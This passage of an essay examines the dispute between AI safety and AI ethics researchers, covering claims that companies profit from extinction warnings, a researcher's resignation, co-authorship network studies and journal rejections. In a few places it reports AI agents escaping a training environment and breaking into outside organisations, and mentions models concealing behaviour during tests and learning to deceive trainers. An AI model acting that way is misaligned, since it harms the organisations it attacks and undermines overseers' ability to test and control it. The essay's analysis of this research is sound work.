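Ball's own argument fits this history better than the magazine's summary of it does. He thinks the companies drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations most people can't understand, and that they eventually came to believe it themselves. That would explain why the public now finds the danger credible, since a company can make an old idea famous, but it can't explain why an academic took up the subject in 2010.

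Safety researchers may find it more awkward that fear of existential risk helped build the AI companies. The AI Now Institute, a New York research group that studies the technology industry's power, wrote in 2025 that the people most vocal about existential risk had done as much as anyone to speed the industry along. Open Philanthropy's early funding of OpenAI and Bankman-Fried's of Anthropic fit that description. Safety researchers can reply that their field existed before these companies, which answers the claim that the companies made up the danger but not the claim that fear of it helped build them.

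### What a company can gain

Fear of a product usually hurts its sales, so the critics have to explain how AI companies could profit from warning about their own. Kayser-Bril himself calls the companies' strategy radically different from that of most 20th-century businesses, which sowed doubt about evidence against their products.

A public warning about AI may relieve the company that issues it of responsibility. According to *The real reason companies are warning*, published in The Independent in 2023, the extinction statement was correct about the risks but also helped the companies that signed it, by making those risks seem to arise naturally, as if nobody were choosing to build the technology and profit from it. In Undark, a law professor who counted some of the signers as friends thought most of them were sincere, but suspected that market forces also played a part.

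AI Now's fuller account begins with AGI. The term dates from 1997, and companies such as OpenAI revived it in the 2010s and later made it central to their marketing. AI Now calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments" because a goal so abstract and absolute takes priority over every other. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, dismissed the climate impact of data centres by saying that people aren't organised to solve the problem anyway. On this reasoning, society should build more data centres and let AGI solve climate change. AI Now observes that someone who promises AGI need only say that everything will change, whereas people who promised technical fixes in the past had to show how the fixes would work.

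The promise also keeps investors paying for ever more computing power, which favours the few companies that already have it. AI Now compares today's projects to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, which also depended on scaling up computing power and data. The Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on the initiative, partly out of fear of Japan, and it failed to meet its own goals.

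AI Now argues that talk of extinction, much like talk of AGI, makes flawed systems look all-powerful and feeds the idea of an arms race in which the United States must keep dangerous tools from China. It also says that warnings encourage people to adopt AI, which it describes as a Streisand effect, where trying to suppress something draws attention to it. It complains, too, that the policy debate has narrowed to whether to speed AI up or slow it down.

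These mechanisms are plausible, but AI Now doesn't measure any of them. For example, it has no figures on whether people who hear the warnings use AI more. The contrast between "flawed" and "all-powerful" is also too simple, because an unreliable system can still do a lot of damage. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that swarms of its AI agents had escaped a training environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic reported that its own agents had broken into outside organisations.

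Companies can also profit from regulation. The journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, accuses AI firms of using unproven extinction warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals while seeking more influence over the rules. For example, if a safety licence cost $20 million a year, a company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $10 million would have to close.

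However, some of the industry's money went to opponents of regulation. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, puts spending by AI-focused political committees in the 2026 US midterm elections at $72.3 million. The main network opposed to state regulation, Leading the Future, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman, and $25 million from each of the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. If fear of AI reliably helped OpenAI, its president would have little reason to fund this network. The network argues that regulation entrenches incumbents, which is also Ahmed's worry, although OpenAI is itself one of the biggest incumbents.

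Fear may also reduce public goodwill towards the companies. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues this about founders who kept telling the public that AI could replace them or worse, then seemed baffled when people believed them. By Gage's count, the industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, although voters can oppose a data centre for reasons unrelated to extinction.

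The hype charge can itself be useful to companies. Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, describes industry insiders and political groups who want AI left unregulated and so spread the idea that AI safety is a "psyop", perhaps run for the big technology companies. Johnston, who heads a group that campaigns against AI companies' misconduct, concedes that many groups warning about AI are well funded too. Few AI ethics scholars want AI left unregulated, so it would be unfair to blame them for these allies. But if scholars become a company's accomplices by repeating a claim that suits it, then so do the AI ethics scholars who make the hype charge.

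### How much an interested warning is worth

A vaccine maker profits when people fear influenza, and influenza kills people anyway. A small calculation shows how much less weight a warning deserves when it comes from a company with something to gain. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a danger is real after a warning are

odds before × P(warning if the danger is real) / P(warning if it is not).

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. A company that likes publicity might have an 80% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. Its warning should raise the reader's estimate only from 10% to about 13%. An academic with nothing to gain might have a 60% chance of issuing a warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it isn't, and that warning should raise the estimate from 10% to 40%.

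The probabilities are invented, but they show why a warning isn't evidence of safety just because the company benefits from giving it. The warning should lower readers' estimate of the danger only if the company is more likely to warn when there is no danger than when there is. An academic loses influence if readers come to think that the academic profits from the warning too, because their estimate then falls back towards 13%, even if the argument is unchanged.

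### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, though not fake. He said that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

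Coxon responded to the hype charge by writing, "This is not a marketing stunt," and added that many executives and senior researchers speak more mildly to the press than in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. Drake Thomas, also at Anthropic, offered to give up his shares for a 1% better chance of survival and denied that the fear was "galaxy brained marketing". Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected these replies and asked whether the staff would still feel that way when Anthropic's planned stock market listing raised billions.

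The best evidence of Coxon's own sincerity is that he left two months before his stock options would have vested, as Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. He also said he was leaving the industry. Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there believed they were building something that could kill everyone. In an open letter that TIME covered in 2024, current and former laboratory staff complained that confidentiality agreements stopped many of them from voicing their concerns publicly, which also suggests that such fears are sincere. A company that regarded its employees' fears as good advertising would have less reason to silence them, although it might welcome vague talk of superintelligence and still want to suppress details about its products.

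None of this answers the claim that companies benefit. According to the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and then published a plan to keep building. *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports that chief executives of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown. A skeptic can accept that everyone involved is frightened and still notice that a resignation in protest gave the company a chance to sound responsible. Within a week, Lennard complained that executives were meanwhile getting incredibly rich.

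### Academics respond

A week after Coxon's posts, the University of Washington asked five of its researchers about the posts and the summer's hacks. Their answers, in UW News' *Q&A* (2026), mixed doubts about the publicity with concern about the systems. Ryan Calo, who had written the 2016 article in *Nature* with Crawford, was a little suspicious of the timing. He wondered whether OpenAI wanted to show that its systems were as scary as Anthropic's, and whether Hugging Face wanted to look relevant before Nvidia bought it. But he found the systems' behaviour concerning. Franziska Roesner, a computer security researcher, was also somewhat alarmed, but by companies connecting complex systems without standard safeguards or audits rather than by a runaway AI. She thought people then sensationalised the predictable results as AI risk. Aylin Caliskan also thought people should expect unforeseen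 exploits by default when such systems get tools to act on other systems.

Chirag Shah said he was in "half-agreement" with Gebru and others who think the big laboratories are creating a scare to distract people from real problems. He also agreed with Hinton about the security threats, and saw no contradiction. The two views are compatible if Gebru is talking about why companies issue warnings and Hinton about what their models can do.

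Noah Smith said people have heard that "the beast got out of the cage" but don't know enough about the cage. How dangerous a model is depends on its tools, permissions and safeguards, and Anthropic's own later analysis showed that its models' alarming behaviour depended heavily on these. Outsiders, including academics on both sides, can't easily check whether a company exaggerated the danger or played it down, because the company has most of the evidence.

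Ball asked why so few journalists had questioned where the warnings came from. Most assumed that the people who make a technology know it best. Ball (2026) had already argued in September, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong. In *Prospect* he cited Bender's complaint about how the news was deciding who counts as an expert, and said that the real argument was about framing, not probabilities. AI Now similarly objects that AGI turns engineers into authorities on medicine or education, while nurses have to fight for a say over AI in patient care, and parents for a say over facial recognition in classrooms.

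A nurse knows more than an engineer about what a ward needs. But neither Ball nor the nurse can tell from outside whether a model conceals its behaviour during a test, and people who have run such tests know more about that. Forecasts are a weaker kind of expertise. If forecasters have often been wrong, Hubinger's 10% is less reliable, but the true figure could be higher as well as lower. Ball prefers framing to probabilities and so avoids the question of how likely the catastrophe is, which is what a safety researcher most wants to know.

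In 2023, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter warned against science fiction presented as science. In October 2026, they responded to the companies' warnings in *Expert Comment*, a piece for the University of Oxford (Mittelstadt and Wachter, 2026). They argued that because the public funds and fuels AI, the public should get more than promises of economic growth from companies that warn of AI's existential risks. People could make that demand whether they believe the warnings or think them exaggerated.

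### Safety advocates accuse Anthropic

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The signers accuse Anthropic of warning that self-improving AI could escape human control while racing to build it first, and of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public". They conclude that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". Critics had long said that talk of existential risk helps attract this kind of support, and the organisation behind the 2023 extinction statement was now making a similar complaint about Anthropic.

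*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) lists the centre's three complaints: that Anthropic warns about AI that builds better AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, that in February it weakened its safety policy by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. These complaints are more specific than most versions of the hype charge, and people can check them against securities filings, successive versions of the policy and lobbying records.

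*The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), a guide for NPR, had described a range of competing voices instead of two opposing sides, and the signatures support this. The signers include Torres, listed as an "Anti-TESCREAL Activist"; Nate Soares, who runs Yudkowsky's institute; Huw Price, who had defended research on existential risk against *Nature*; Rumman Chowdhury, known for her work on algorithmic bias; and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. The site's list of prominent signers doesn't include Gebru, Bender or Mitchell. People who disagree this much can sign the same text because it attributes the warning about losing control to Anthropic, so they needn't believe it themselves. This allows people who think superintelligence is a fantasy to sign in opposition to the branding, alongside people who expect it by 2030 and oppose the race.

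The signers have interests as well. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, and one of xAI's founders signed. So did a founder of Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. If Anthropic's profit from its warnings is a reason to discount them, these interests are a reason to discount the signatures somewhat too. *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) calls the coalition "rare". *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November. Investors seemed undeterred, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion.

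For academics, the statement is the best available reply to the claim that anyone who repeats the warning helps the companies. David Krueger at Montreal, Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT and Stephen Casper at Harvard all work on AI safety, and all signed. Whether a warning helps a company depends largely on what the person giving it asks for. The three used the danger as a reason to distrust a company when it was asking the public for money. In 2023, by contrast, professors had signed a sentence alongside chief executives without asking anything of the companies.

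### Funding, model access and former students

The hype charge is most personal when an academic who warns of extinction takes an AI company's money, because a colleague can point to the payment. The academic can answer part of the charge by disclosing the amount, the conditions, and whether anyone in the laboratory owns shares in the company. A $50,000 computing grant with no conditions gives a reader much less reason for doubt than funding that covers half a professor's salary and lets the company veto publication. But disclosure doesn't remove bias, and a hostile referee can quote it against the academic.

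Refusing company money is a stronger answer, but refusing access to the models can ruin the research. Academics could help answer Smith's question about the cage if a company let them see the tools and permissions it gave its agents. They might then hesitate to publish anything that would end their access, but without it they must rely on what the company chooses to publish or work on models that anyone can download. A written agreement could guarantee access for a fixed period and let the university decide whether to publish. A government body or a group of universities could also arrange access for many researchers, so that no company could punish one of them for an unwelcome result.

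Ties to former students are harder to deal with because an academic can't undo them. A supervisor whose best students went to Anthropic may hear about dangers before the public does, like the people who take the risks, and hope that the company will hire the next student. Critics may seize on such a tie, as Gebru did with Hinton's former student at OpenAI. Disclosure forms don't cover friendships, but the academic can mention them when reviewing a company's work or advising a government on it, and can leave that job to someone else.

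Some critics have industry ties too, such as Crawford at Microsoft and the Google vice president who co-wrote the Noema essay. Their employers could have gained from public indifference to the risk of extinction, much as Anthropic may have gained from public alarm about it.

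## Reviewing, publication and co-authorship from 2020 to 2026

Co-authorship is easier to study than peer review, because published papers list their authors, while a referee's reasons for rejecting a paper usually reach only the editor and the authors. If the three charges have made it professionally risky for safety and ethics researchers to collaborate, there should be fewer joint papers than there would otherwise have been, but that number is hard to estimate.

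### Who writes with whom

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. Nine of these cover machine learning or language processing in general, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and a small conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They drew up 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, and kept any paper that used at least one. In a test on 225 papers they had labelled by hand, this filter caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but it also let through many from neither field. They therefore used a language model to classify the 11,831 papers that passed, based on their titles and abstracts, and kept those mainly about safety or ethics. Two people checked 120 of the classifications, and each agreed with more than 90% of them. That left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

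"Safety" in this study is much broader than existential risk. The list of terms includes "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "interpretability", "human feedback", "testing" and "validation". Someone who makes image classifiers less sensitive to noise can count as a safety researcher even if they have never considered extinction. If only people who write about extinction were penalized, the effect could easily be missed in these totals.

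Roytburg and Miller then excluded authors with only one paper and linked any two of the remaining 4,564 who had written together. Their main measure, homophily, is the share of links that join people of the same kind, and it was 83.1%. Safety authors had 73.5% of their links with other safety authors, and ethics authors had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics authors.

To interpret the 83.1%, one needs to know what it would be if people chose their co-authors at random, and that depends on what happened to the authors who had used vocabulary from both fields, about half of the total. If they formed a third group, random pairing would give a homophily of only 38%. But the published percentages fit a count with two groups. For each link between a safety author and an ethics author, 73.5% implies 0.735/0.265, or about 2.77, links between two safety authors, and 68.2% implies 0.682/0.318, or about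 2.14, links between two ethics authors. Homophily is then

(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 0.831,

which is exactly the published figure.

To get two groups, Roytburg and Miller must have assigned at least some mixed authors to either safety or ethics, but they don't explain how. By their definitions, a purely safety author has written only purely safety papers and a purely ethics author only purely ethics papers, so the two can never have shared a paper. If the study had dropped all the mixed authors, homophily would have been 100%.

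Suppose the mixed authors divide in the same proportion as the others, 1,233 on the safety side to 1,003 on the ethics side. Safety authors then make up 55.1% of the total, and two authors picked at random are of the same kind with probability

0.551² + 0.449² ≈ 0.505.

The ratio of links worked out above gives almost the same share of same-field pairs under random pairing, 50.6%, without any assumption about the mixed authors. (If every mixed author counted as safety, that share would be about 66%, the highest possible.) About 83% of actual links join people in the same field, compared with the roughly 50% expected from random pairing. Links between the fields are therefore about a third as common as they would be if people were paired at random.

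Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two sets of 1,000 randomised networks. In one set, they kept the links as they were and shuffled the safety and ethics labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of links but randomised whom the links led to. Homophily was significantly higher in the real network than in either set, so chance doesn't explain the separation.

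### What specialisation would produce

Some of the separation arises because the study labels authors using the same papers that link them to each other. In a hypothetical field, everyone writes three papers, tosses a coin to decide whether each is about safety or ethics, and gets the label of the majority. Two people who have written one safety paper together will each be labelled "safety" if at least one of their other two papers is about safety, which has a probability of 3/4. They get the same label with probability (3/4)² + (1/4)², or 62.5%, even though nobody in this field prefers either topic. Both randomised comparisons break the connection between a person's label and their papers, so neither allows for this effect.

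Ordinary specialisation could explain most of the rest. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, whose members write 90% of their papers in their home field and 10% in the other. They choose co-authors from whoever is working on the topic, without avoiding the other group. Each author on a safety paper then has a 90% chance of coming from the safety group, so the probability that any two of them come from the same group is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. This is close to the 83.1% that Roytburg and Miller found.

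The example doesn't prove that specialisation is the whole explanation, since people may specialise partly because they have learned that working across the two fields is unpleasant. It would help to compare safety and ethics with two neighbouring fields that aren't in dispute, such as computer vision and language processing. If homophily there were also around 83%, the dispute between safety and ethics would explain little of their separation. It would also help to compare years. If the charges drove people apart, links between the fields should have become rarer after the spring of 2023, but Roytburg and Miller combine all the years.

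The subjects of safety and ethics papers have, if anything, converged. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the papers' titles and abstracts year by year and found them growing more alike, mainly because safety papers were moving closer to the typical ethics paper. They warn that some of this trend could come from researchers using AI to help them write, which may be making them sound the same.

Conferences also keep researchers apart. About a fifth of the 6,442 papers appeared at FAccT or AIES. An ethics scholar who attends FAccT every year will meet other ethics scholars there and probably write with them.

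### The people in between

Roytburg and Miller also conclude that links between the fields depend on very few people. They found the shortest chain of co-authors between each safety author and each ethics author, and counted how many of these chains pass through the best-connected people. The top 5%, about 230 people, are on 88.1% of the chains, and the top 1% are on 58.0%. The paper's abstract instead attributes more than 85% of the bridging connections to 5% of papers, although the detailed results are about authors.

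These figures are less striking when compared with the randomised networks. With shuffled labels, the top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains, and with randomised links they carry 77.0%. Any network in which a few people write very many papers depends on those people, regardless of how people are assigned to the two groups. Roytburg and Miller describe the bridges as fragile because they weaken quickly when the busiest authors are removed. Removing 200 authors reduces the share carried by the top 5% to 50.8%, but with shuffled labels it falls to 47.5%, a slightly larger drop.

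Removing the 400 best-connected authors raises homophily to 90.7%, so these authors account for more than their share of the links between the fields. This is partly because someone with 60 papers has had more chances to write on both subjects. Still, working across the two fields hasn't left them short of collaborators, though a doctoral student with two papers might find it harder.

The two fields are also not very far apart in the co-authorship network. Within five co-authorship links, 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author are connected, compared with 21.5% when the field labels are random. The figure for pairs of ethics authors is 15.0%, so an ethics author is slightly more likely to be connected to a random safety author within five links than to a random ethics author. By seven links, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer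 statistically significant.

None of this evidence shows how often researchers decline invitations to co-author. A safety researcher who asked ten ethics scholars to write a paper together and got ten refusals would look the same in it as one who never asked.

Some ethics scholars have a reason to refuse co-authorship with safety researchers, whatever the individual researcher's views. At the 2025 Conference on Language Modeling, which both communities attend, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked people worried about present problems and those worried about existential ones to be willing to change their minds. A reply published by the Brown University Data Science Institute (2025) called this a nice sentiment but objected that it treated the two sides as equally funded and supported. Someone who feels outspent may hesitate to lend their name and reputation to a better-funded group's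 project, even if they like the people in it. The safety researcher would then lose a co-author because of a version of the distraction charge.

### Four ways to treat the other field

Co-authorship reveals little about what people write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied this directly in 3,555 papers, 1,775 from ethics and 1,780 from safety. They distinguish four modes of engagement. In radical confrontation, researchers try to discredit the other field. In disengagement, they don't discuss it in any depth. In compartmentalised coexistence, they set the concerns of both fields side by side without discussing the tension between them. In critical bridging, they face the disagreements and look for problems that both fields can work on.

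To classify the papers, the language model GPT-6 Luna read each one and gave it two scores from 1 to 4. The engagement score measures how directly the paper addresses the other field's positions, and the integration score measures how far it brings the two fields' concerns together. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. The model could not score 19 papers because their full text was not available online.

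| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 95.97% | 94.81% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 came from ethics. Ethics scholars were therefore more than four times as likely as safety researchers to write one, a difference much too large to be due to chance. This matches safety researchers' sense of who is attacking whom. But FAccT and AIES together published those 26 papers over about seven and a half years, or three or four a year.

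Most papers never mention the other field, including 75% of ethics papers and 60% of safety papers. Among ethics papers that mention safety, 5.5% are confrontational and 4.8% are attempts to connect the two fields. Among safety papers that mention ethics, 0.9% are confrontational and 5.4% are attempts to connect them. Most of the rest mention the other field only in passing.

Not all of the 95.4% of papers that count as disengaged reflect a decision to ignore the other field, although Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal. They instructed the model not to treat a shared topic as engagement, and to give the lowest score to any paper that doesn't address the other field as a field. By this rule, a paper that proposes a better fairness metric for loan decisions is disengaged from AI safety, and a proof about reinforcement learning is disengaged from AI ethics.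 Few researchers writing such papers will have had any reason to mention the other field.

The label "radical confrontation" may be too strong for some of the 32 papers. A paper gets the label if it scores high on engagement and low on integration, so a courteous article that argues at length against the other field's priorities could qualify. One of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's examples is the argument that people who fear losing control of AI assume the systems work, when many systems in use don't. This argument is about the subject and doesn't attack anyone's character, though a safety researcher may think it misses the point.

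On the other hand, the model may have missed some confrontational papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked all 172 papers that it first placed in one of the three rare modes, but only 100 of those it called disengaged. If just one in 100 disengaged papers were really confrontational, that would add about 34 papers and double the confrontational total. A sample of 100 is too small to rule that out.

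The check also turned up a good deal of disagreement. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh measured it with Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

which is 0 when two raters agree no more often than chance would have them agree and 1 when they always agree. The first results were 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they then read the model's explanation and changed their own score if they found it justified. Kappa rose to 0.68 and 0.62, but these later figures partly measure how persuasive they found the model's explanations. The exact count of 32 is therefore uncertain, though it would take a very large error to make open hostility common.

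Even scholars who engage with the other side seldom reject its claims about a particular danger or remedy. A second model, GPT-6.1 Sol, recorded the positions on risks and ways of reducing them in the 163 papers in the three rare modes. Of 1,254 positions, 71% were endorsements, 26% were qualified, and only about 17 positions were outright objections. Nobody checked this coding independently, but it suggests that scholars in both fields argue more about which problems deserve priority and who gets to define them than about whether the problems exist.

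These results suggest which researchers are most exposed to a referee from the other side. More than a third of the confrontational papers deal with how machines learn what people want, and some ethics scholars doubt that people's conflicting values can be combined into a single target for machines to learn. None deals with making models robust to attack, which is a topic of about a fifth of the disengaged papers. Someone who writes about aligning AI with "human values" will therefore soon be asked whose values those are, while someone who studies robustness can probably publish for years without encountering the dispute.

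Neither study includes a paper that a referee blocked because of its topic, unless it later found another outlet.

### Seven desk rejections

Jakub Growiec, an economist at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics who also advises Poland's central bank, has given the fullest public account of how referees reviewed a paper about existential risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, March 2025) sets out scenarios for economic growth and human extinction in a world with very advanced AI. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as extinction. Growiec and Prettner found that in most circumstances even a very small probability of extinction justifies spending more on reducing it.

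According to Growiec, audiences at conferences and seminars liked the paper and nobody objected much. But seven journal editors rejected it without sending it to referees. One of them, the editor of *Futures*, a journal about possible futures, wrote that the results might be interesting but the topic was outside the journal's scope.

An eighth journal sent the paper out for review, and both referees were against it. The first complained that the probabilities were subjective and had no empirical support. This referee also found the definitions of alignment and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) too abstract, with no practical way to apply them, and considered the assumption that an AI takeover could never be reversed too absolute. The second referee, in a report of four short sentences, also found too little factual basis.

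Growiec answered that the probabilities have to be subjective, because there are no past cases of humanity losing control of a superhuman AI and dying out. He added that the main result doesn't depend on any particular number. The second reply is better, although a referee could still ask how small the probability can get before the result fails. He also said there are no practical routes to alignment to describe, because nobody has solved the problem yet.

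The editor and the referees cited scope, evidence and abstraction. None of these reasons resembles the distraction charge, since nobody told Growiec and Prettner to study biased lending or the labour market instead. Nobody accused them of advertising for AI companies or of holding longtermist or eugenicist beliefs either. The complaint about probabilities overlaps with one that some ethics scholars make about safety research, but an economist who prefers data to scenarios would make it without having heard of those scholars.

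Even at a journal about the future, an editor who finds talk of extinction embarrassing may call it out of scope. An experiment described in *Publishing Without Journals* (2026) gives good grounds for doubting the reasons journals give for rejecting papers. Editors and reviewers received papers that their own journals had already published, and only three of the 38 noticed. Nine of the papers went through review again, and referees rejected eight of them, mostly for "serious methodological flaws". Since the same journals had accepted these papers before, such flaws are unlikely to have been the real reason.

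Growiec thought that journals prefer empirical studies, even though AI changes so fast that the data are soon out of date. He also suspected that editors, like other people, avoid thinking about their own death, and that they see little to gain from publishing a prediction that, if correct, would leave nobody alive to cite it. Elsewhere, he blamed reviewers who hate unfamiliar setups and editors who avoid risks. He said that economists typically assume AI will always be a tool that people control, and that a small change to an established model is much easier to publish. He doesn't mention AI ethics in any of these explanations.

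Another researcher replied that about ten papers on transformative AI had passed peer review after many rejections, and that work on surviving a nuclear winter was even harder to publish. This is one person's experience. No movement of ethics scholars accuses nuclear winter researchers of serving an industry, so if their papers meet the same resistance, the likelier cause is that referees distrust research on catastrophes that have never happened.

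Seven rejections in a row may also be less unusual than they sound. If each journal rejects 80% of its submissions without review, an ordinary paper has a 21% chance of being rejected this way seven times in a row. At a rate of 60%, the chance is under 3%. The actual rates at these journals would matter a lot, as would the order in which Growiec and Prettner tried them, because authors often start with the most selective. People whose papers are accepted easily seldom write about it, so public accounts are mostly about bad luck or bad treatment.

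Growiec lists *The Economics of p(doom)* among his publications as an open-access article in the 2026 volume of *Economic Modelling*. Growiec and Prettner (2026) released its replication files at the end of May, less than 15 months after the preprint, which is not slow for economics. Growiec had already covered the subject in *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec, 2024), which has "longtermism" among its keywords and appeared in *Technological and Economic Development of Economy* a year after *Nature*'s editorial against talk of AI doomsday. The rejections of the 2026 paper took up his time and a good deal of his patience, and may have kept it out of a better-known journal.

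### Looking for the charges in referees' reports

None of the three charges appears as the reason for rejecting a paper on existential risk in any known referee report, programme committee statement or public discussion on OpenReview, the website where several large AI conferences handle their reviewing. Such cases may exist, since most reports are confidential and nobody seems to have searched the public ones systematically for these charges.

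Public reviews are also an incomplete sample. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) includes a survey question about why some researchers don't submit to conferences that publish all their reviews. More than half of those who had held back mentioned resubmission bias, the tendency of reviewers to judge a paper more harshly when they know another conference has rejected it. Some said they had received word-for-word copies of old reviews after rewriting the paper. Others worried that a false or malicious comment would stay permanently attached to their work. Researchers who expect hostility because of their topic have more reason than most to avoid such conferences, so the most hostile reviews may be the least likely to become public. Referees may also leave hostile remarks, such as those about eugenics, out of reviews they know will be published.

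It is easier to see which papers conferences have accepted. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) argue that AI systems more capable than people could learn to deceive their trainers to get a higher reward. ICLR, one of the three most prestigious machine learning conferences, accepted the paper for 2024, at the height of the dispute. Some authors name the subject openly. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues put "Existential Risk" in the full title of *Position*, which is about how gradual improvements in AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Their co-authors include David Krueger, whose colleagues once changed the subject when he mentioned extinction. Among ethics venues, AIES accepted Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's paper on AI as an existential risk factor, and *Ethics and Information Technology* accepted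 the paper by Swoboda and colleagues.

These acceptances rule out a general ban, but accepted papers may still have been judged more harshly than they deserved. Such a penalty would lower acceptance rates, but it would be difficult to detect. Suppose a conference accepts 30% of comparable papers on other speculative topics and 20% of those on existential risk. An 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance would require almost 300 submissions of each kind. The ten conferences that Silva and Oduro studied accepted only 28 papers mainly about such dangers in six years. Unless they rejected far more, only a very large penalty could be detected.

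A single rejection is even weaker evidence of prejudice against a topic. In 2014 and 2021, the organisers of NeurIPS sent some submissions to two separate committees. According to *Publishing Without Journals*, about half of the papers that one committee accepted would have been rejected if the process had been run again. Different referees might therefore have accepted a paper whose author blames its topic for the rejection. This randomness could also hide real prejudice, because a hostile referee's low score looks much like any other low score.

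Anonymous reviewing offers some protection against the ideology charge. At a 2017 conference, reviewers who could see authors' names favoured famous authors and prestigious institutions significantly more than reviewers of the same papers who couldn't. In double-blind reviewing, authors normally leave out their names and acknowledgements, so a referee doesn't learn that Open Philanthropy paid for the work. But the referee can still see the topic, and can conclude from that alone that the paper is a distraction.

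Some organisers have written rules for contested subjects. ICML, another of the three leading machine learning conferences, has a separate track for position papers, where it welcomes controversial topics. It tells reviewers to judge whether a position is compelling and deserves greater exposure, regardless of whether they agree with it. This should help an author whose referee thinks extinction unlikely. It helps less against the distraction charge, because a referee who believes existential risk already has too much exposure could reject the paper and still follow the rule.

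### A complaint from the other direction

The clearest public claim that reviewers judged a paper by their own loyalties comes from critics of existential risk research. Luke Kemp and a co-author wrote a paper arguing that the field relied too heavily on one utopian and technological way of thinking, and that its methods were neither rigorous nor safe. In the forum post *Luke Kemp and I just published a paper which criticises existential risk*, the co-author says the best predictor of a reviewer's hostility was how strongly they identified with effective altruism. Some people who read the paper in advance tried to stop its publication, largely because they feared it would offend important funders. Senior scholars said in private that criticising leading effective altruists might cost them their grants. Kemp and the co-author say they don't know whether this fear was justified.

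This is a first-person report by people with a stake in the matter, and they name none of the reviewers. But unlike Growiec's account, it includes a reason, given by the reviewers themselves, that is unrelated to the paper's quality. It also complicates the picture of existential risk researchers as the side that suffers professionally, because agreeing with the critics was risky within their own field, where effective altruists provide much of the money.

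## Hiring, students and campus reputation

### Lost mentors and a taboo

Luke Kemp wrote the paper with Carla Cremer, the former effective altruist whom Gebru and Torres quote on IQ. She wrote that they lost friends, collaborators and mentors over it. The paper went through 28 versions and had more than 20 readers. Besides the worries about funding, there were arguments over whether it would upset the scholars it criticised. Some readers accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions, while others thanked them privately and asked not to be named. In the comments, Will MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, said he was sorry to hear this and offered to pay for more criticism of the same kind.

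Cremer and Kemp say under their own names what they lost, though the mentors might remember the arguments differently. Existential risk researchers' complaints about AI ethics scholars are usually vaguer.

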